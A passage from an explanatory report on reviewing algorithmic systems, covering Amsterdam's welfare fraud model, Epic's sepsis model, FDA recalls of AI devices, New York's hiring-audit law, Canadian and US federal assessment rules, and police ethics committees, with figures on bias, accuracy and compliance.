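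The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes people on benefits, objected in March 2022, writing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already accepted some of the council's suggestions, such as removing age from the model, and it went ahead despite the objection. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

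In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias: they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

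The size of such a gap depends on how the tester measures it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
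| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But among applicants whose applications were sound, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. On the last measure, the model appears harsher towards Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no imperfect model can equalise all four measures.

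The analysts tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the register entry, the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

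The 2023 pilot contradicted both findings. (It ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

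The published accounts disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on older figures and is less certain.

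The model produced the extra flags because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications with serious mistakes and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications have serious mistakes, the model flags 450, and 100 of those flags are wrong. If only 70 do, the same model flags 235, and most of those flags (186) are wrong. A reviewer could have predicted this problem from the training data, and the city could have reduced it by raising the 0.56 threshold.

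Nobody has explained the reversed bias as well. Some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups.

The project team wanted about twelve more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

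Critics of prior review can point out that in this case, years of assessments produced a confident verdict that a few months of live use overturned. Supporters can reply that the first test caught a serious bias before it affected anyone, and that the city knew what to measure in the pilot because it had already defined fairness. Without that work, the city might have launched the original model for every applicant and never counted the wrongful flags.

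The city also missed a bias against full-time parents that it could have found earlier. Lighthouse Reports discovered that the original model wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and that the reweighting widened the gap. A bias test covers only the groups that testers choose to compare, and the city had never checked how the model treated parents.

### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals used one medical model for years before it was independently tested. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It scored hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Early treatment saves lives.

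In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A perfect model would get 1 on this measure and a coin toss 0.5. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

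Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Some weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model were visible in its design. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection. A hospital could have raised both objections before installing the model by asking what it predicted and what data it used.

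Performance also varied by hospital, which no description of the model could have shown. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that scores in independent tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old one at every site, but false alarms remained common. When the hospitals set the model to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

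The risk score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. This is good evidence for testing a model where it will be used, even if the developer has tested it well elsewhere.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the second version, but again nobody had yet published an independent test of it across several health systems. More than 100 organisations still used the first version, four years after the Michigan results.

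Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Because the model was in use, its alerts could affect which patients were counted as having sepsis. The researchers' definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had correctly predicted. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

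Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by testing the second version before using it. In 2024 the model scored patients during 198,494 visits while the hospitals hid the scores from doctors and nurses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with which patients had sepsis. The model's performance was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. At a setting that caught 82% of cases under one definition, staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

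Because the scores were hidden from doctors, they could not harm or help any patient, and the test could not measure how doctors would respond to an alert. Dutta and colleagues warn that good statistical performance in such a test does not necessarily lead to better care.

### Recalls of medical devices

Most of the evidence comes from medical devices, because the FDA keeps public records of both their authorisation and their recall. By July 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, according to TechTarget. Nearly all went through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not have to test it on patients in a prospective trial. This is mandatory prior review, but the FDA requires much less evidence for it than for a new drug.

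*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

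The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. If 4% of the devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, that ratio would imply recalls for about 10% of the others.

This does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips validation may be careless in other ways too. Some companies may have tested their devices without publishing the results, and the data exclude software fixes that nobody labelled a recall. Newer devices had also had little time to fail. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

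A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall than devices with published studies. But the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no effect. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

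They also found signs of problems that arise in use. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall risk more than three times as high, though this estimate is also very uncertain. A test of the software alone would not show that a tired nurse will misread the screen.

The recall data therefore moderately support better testing before sale, and show that many faults remain after FDA clearance for later review to find. Recall counts exclude faults that nobody noticed. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on patients in advance, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

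### Approving changes in advance

Review before deployment is especially difficult for software that its maker keeps updating. If every update needs a new review, the maker may leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay. Without further reviews, the version in use may soon be very different from the one the reviewer approved.

The FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. When a company applies to sell a device, it can also describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

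Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and plans to retrain it twice a year. In its plan, the company could commit to testing each new version on 5,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of tumours overall and in each age group. A version that finds 93% overall but only 85% in patients over 75 would fail, and hospitals would keep using the old one.

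A city council could approve the welfare model on similar terms, allowing the office to retrain it as long as the error rates for different groups stayed within a set limit. This would combine review before and after deployment, because the council would set the test in advance and the office would run it on new data. The plan works only if the office follows it honestly, and it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. If the pool of applicants changes while the software stays the same, the plan will not reveal any resulting problems unless it also requires regular monitoring.

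### The end of a disclosure rule

Hospitals can test a model better if they know how the developer built it. From January 2025, US rules required certified health record software to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what its known limits were. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

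The health department proposed removing these requirements in December 2025 and finalised the change on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule scaled back the proposal considerably, but it still drops the disclosures. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) puts most of the changes into effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. The department expects to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs from the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification requirements with little or no connection to the disclosures.

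The old rule gave hospitals information for their own review before installing a sepsis model, but they could ignore it and install the model anyway. The rule did not require anyone to approve the model or prove that it worked. Large hospital groups can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Epic already tells its customers how it developed its sepsis model. A small hospital with no data scientists and little bargaining power probably loses more without the rule. The rule was in force for less than two years, which may be too short to learn whether it changed what hospitals bought.

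### Silent runs and pilots

Mass General Brigham's test is often called a silent run, in which the system scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. It is still prior review because, unlike in a pilot, the scores don't affect any decisions.

| Type of review | What it can add | Whom the system's errors can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Missing legal basis, poor target variable | Nobody |
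| Test on old cases | Unequal error rates among people like those in the records | Nobody |
| Silent run | Errors on today's cases in this particular place | Nobody |
| Monitored pilot | How staff and applicants respond | People in the pilot |
| Review in full use | Rare faults, gradual changes, feedback | Everyone the system scores |

A silent run of the reweighted Smart Check on new applications might have revealed the reversed bias without affecting anyone. But silent runs are harder to do for welfare than for sepsis. Doctors usually find out whether a patient has sepsis even if they never saw a score, while a welfare office learns whether an application was honest only by checking it. Experts can review the paperwork without contacting the applicant, as they did in Amsterdam's first test, but they may miss what a full investigation would find.

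A small pilot limits how many people a fault can harm, but it may not reveal the fault. Suppose 1,600 applicants are half men and half women, and the model wrongly flags 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the same 22% gap that Amsterdam found. A model that treated both sexes equally would still produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15% of the time. To have a good chance of distinguishing a real gap of this size from chance, the city would need about 6,000 applicants, and it would wrongly flag several hundred more people.

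A city should therefore decide before a pilot how large a gap it needs to detect, what result would end the project, and how it will compensate people it wrongly investigates. It should also have caseworkers screen some applications without the model for comparison. San Francisco ran a long trial of police trackers, but the Board's findings include no figures from it, so a long trial does not guarantee useful evidence.

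Even a well-run three-month pilot will end before the city retrains the welfare model on the investigations that the model prompted. If high scores in one neighbourhood lead to more investigations there, and retraining on those investigations raises the scores further, the first sign may come two or three years after launch, and only if the office still investigates some applications chosen at random.

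## Are required reviews carried out, and is advice followed?

If most deployers ignore a mandatory review, a legislature that makes it advisory loses only the reviews that the other deployers were carrying out. If deployers routinely follow advice, the loss may be even smaller.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The law requires an audit but does not require anyone to approve the software. The employer hires the auditor, and the law sets no level of bias at which the employer must stop using the software.

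The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.84. Under the 20% rule of thumb that Tutt borrowed, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws still apply.

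In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up email to employers turned up 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

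The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may also have emailed its notices, or posted everything where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

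Under the city's definition, employers can easily fall outside the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, a hospital that uses software to rank nurses needs an audit if the score counts for 40% of the decision and the interview for 30%, but not if the two figures are reversed. A rejected nurse cannot see the weights in either case. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

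An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to hide it, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference, but these figures aren't enough to prove it.

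A longer search found more audits but no sign of wide compliance. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports, by November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of it may fall outside the law.

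Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the published ratios. Suppose that in the example above, 40 more women had applied without stating their sex, and the software had advanced 10 of them. The true rate for women would then be 52 of 140, or 37%, and the true ratio would be 0.74, but the published ratio would still be 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so someone rejected last year may be unable to find the audit that applied to them.

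The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

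The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement now that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. This prediction concerns the department's work in general, and bias audits are a small part of that work.

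The law changed some behaviour even though it was so weakly enforced. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using its software for New York jobs. Without the law, most of the 116 audits would probably not be public, so researchers could not have found their weaknesses.

### Canada's published assessments

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, Canadian federal departments must publish the results of their impact questionnaire before a system goes into production. The directive covers decisions such as who is eligible for benefits and whether to investigate someone's conduct, according to the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

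Departments have published few assessments compared with the number of tools they use. In April 2024, a database compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all in federal bodies, while departments had published 18 assessments. World Privacy Forum found that nearly half of the published assessments came from the department that handles immigration.

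The comparison makes compliance look worse than it is, because many of those tools do not help make decisions about individual people. Others are exempt. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system from before April 2020 needs no assessment unless the department significantly modifies it. The directive also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefit. In the Netherlands, the tax office ran the childcare benefits model.

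The Canadian government has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems. It says officials compiled the register from the assessments, freedom-of-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so the assessments alone evidently did not provide a full list. With the register, a journalist can at least look for a listed system's assessment and, if there isn't one, ask the department why.

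The assessments vary in quality partly because of who wrote them. Information technology staff often completed the early ones by themselves, and an official told World Privacy Forum that quality improves when lawyers and specialists in the subject take part. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

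### US federal agencies after the April 2026 deadline

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set similar rules for US federal agencies in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to test and assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety before using it. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make existing systems comply or stop using them, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

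A new administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with OMB's M-25-21, which still requires review and other minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI". JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that this single category replaced the separate ones for rights and safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deployment, then monitor it, train its users and give people a way to appeal. They had 365 days to comply and must disclose any waivers. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

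The main change was therefore to the date and the categories. Agencies got another sixteen months, until 3 April 2026. After that deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their public lists of AI systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results, including these:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
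|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Has one high-impact use, which it says complies |
| NASA | Has one high-impact use, with no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no appeal process for two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one system as not high-impact; another does not yet comply |
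| Energy | Relabelled two AI assistants as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated list and no reply |

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect at Veterans Affairs, which stopped four of its 94 high-impact uses, although it might have dropped some of them anyway. The Department of Labor also said it had paused or ended any use that failed the standards. But most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. A completed entry on a list shows that an agency claims to have tested a system, but not how good the test was.

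Some of the most intrusive systems belong to agencies that published nothing new. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person and search a database for a match. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about most of the safeguards since March 2024.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by relabeling a system, much as a New York employer can by changing the weight it gives a score. The Department of Energy may well have been right to relabel its two systems, since both are general-purpose office assistants. Still, the agency that would have to apply the safeguards decides whether they are required. Relabeling may also attract no attention, whereas a waiver must be justified and disclosed. This may help explain why FedScoop found few agencies using waivers. The Department of Energy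 is one of them, with a waiver for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### The West Midlands Police committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has taken its data projects to an advisory committee since 2019. The elected commissioner who oversees the force set up the committee, which meets about every three months and includes volunteers with expertise in law, data science and ethics. The chief constable makes the decisions, but the committee can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or advise a change of course for a project already in use.

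*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022), written by the committee's chair, reports that the committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. The force's data laboratory submitted 13 of them. Some were meant to predict who would commit a serious crime, and others to find patterns, such as differences in how police treated ethnic groups.

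One national project, called Most Serious Violence, was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. At best, 38% of the people it flagged would have gone on to commit such an offence. The committee advised against going ahead because of the poor accuracy and because the police had proposed too few limits on how officers might act on a prediction. The developers then dropped the project, partly because of this advice and partly because they had found a coding error that meant the real accuracy was even lower.

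In other cases the advice changed a project. A model for managing known offenders originally used records of police searches, including those where officers found nothing. Committee members worried that this would introduce bias from how officers choose whom to search, and the laboratory removed the records of searches that found nothing. A police interviewee said the model lost no accuracy.

The fullest study of the committee is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). The researchers read the committee's minutes and interviewed ten members, six people from the police and the laboratory, and ten community representatives. They concluded that the committee influences how projects are designed and used. Oswald led the study while chairing the committee, so it is not an independent evaluation, but it includes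 plenty of criticism.

One police interviewee remembered acting on many recommendations and could not recall dismissing any. Laboratory staff said they sometimes warned colleagues that they were not prepared to defend a proposal before the committee. A committee member, however, said the laboratory's revisions did not always address the problem.

Another police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission. The committee has no power to give or refuse permission, but if staff wait for its advice before using a tool, that advice works much like approval. A new chief constable could end this practice without changing any rule.

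No public document records what happened to each recommendation, so nobody can calculate how often the force follows the advice. One committee member said that numerous projects had stopped after review. Another saw a "tiny chance" that some projects were going ahead without the committee's knowledge.

The committee is also weaker after launch, because projects have no fixed date by which they must return to it. The force evaluated the offender model in 2022 and found that only 38% of its high-risk predictions were correct, a smaller share than in the original tests. Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the committee's minutes on this decline. The members are volunteers, and some struggle with the technical detail.

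The committee, which now has a wider remit and a new name, gives more recent examples in its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. Members describe how they influenced a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls, which now tells callers that they are not speaking to a person and lets them bypass it to reach one. The panel also questioned the accuracy of a model that estimates which stalking cases will lead to serious harm, and asked the force to bring it back to the panel after further work.

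### When the adviser objects to the whole project

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting, Axon announced that it would develop them anyway, and nine board members resigned. The company then paused the project. The resignations and the publicity they attracted stopped Axon, at least for a time, after the board's vote had failed to.

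Amsterdam likewise accepted its Participation Council's changes to Smart Check but not the council's objection to the whole experiment. Organisations may be more willing to adjust a project than to abandon it, because adjusting it is usually easier. A handful of cases is too few to establish this, and the Most Serious Violence case is evidence against it.

Accepting advice also achieves little if the advice misses the main fault. The Australian government accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations on Robodebt but kept raising unlawful debts.

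### A weak mandate or a respected adviser

Advice that most deployers follow can prevent more harm than a mandate that few obey. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems have a serious fault, and a review finds half of these faults. Under a weak mandate, 30% of deployers carry out the review and repair nine in ten of the faults it finds, which removes 2.7 faults per 100 systems. With a respected adviser, 80% of deployers ask for a review and repair six in ten, which removes 4.8. The mandate would remove as many only if about 53% of deployers obeyed it.

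These numbers are invented, and the least certain is the share of deployers who would ask for advice. The West Midlands committee was the first of its kind in British policing, and England and Wales have 43 local forces. A force that volunteers for scrutiny is probably more careful than average. If 10% of deployers asked, advice would remove 0.6 faults, fewer than the weak mandate would. The committee therefore shows that advice can work well in a willing organisation, but it is weak evidence of how many organisations are willing.

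A mandate also makes failure easier to prove. The Comptroller could compare New York's published audits with a legal standard and count the shortcomings, and reporters could ask federal agencies about a deadline. In the West Midlands, researchers had to interview 26 people to get a rough idea of whether anyone followed the advice, and nobody could have taken the police force to court even for ignoring all of it.

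This advantage depends on how legislators write the rule. Local Law 144 creates a duty that outsiders can cite, but they can seldom prove a breach, because an employer can decide privately that the duty does not apply and a rejected applicant cannot sue under the law. Legislators could make breaches easier to prove by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses such software and why the law does or does not cover it. A false statement would then be a breach that an inspector could prove. A public collection of past audits would also help.

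An advisory scheme could become easier to check in the same way if the force published each recommendation with its response and what it eventually did, as Oswald and colleagues propose. A legislature could require this publication while leaving the force free to reject the advice, though the requirement would probably reduce candour somewhat.

### What the records leave out

None of these sources shows whether people were better off. A New York employer may comply fully and still reject the same applicants, because the law requires an audit but does not require employers to fix any problems the audit finds. A posted audit also cannot show whether the employer fixed a fault shortly beforehand. The law achieved more than the published ratios suggest if many employers did so, and less if they kept bad results private.

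The largest gap in the evidence concerns systems that nobody proposed because they would have to be reviewed. No inventory lists systems that a department considered and decided not to buy. The employer that stopped using its software for New York jobs is a rare known case, and researchers learned of it only because the company answered an email. The West Midlands laboratory may have talked colleagues out of other projects before the committee saw any papers.

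Counting only completed reviews leaves out systems that agencies decided not to adopt because a review was required. The count understates the protection the requirement gave if it deterred a biased fraud model, and the harm it did if it deterred a model that would have found families eligible for food aid. An agency with no assessments on file may have ignored the rule, or the rule may have deterred it from buying a system, whether good or bad.
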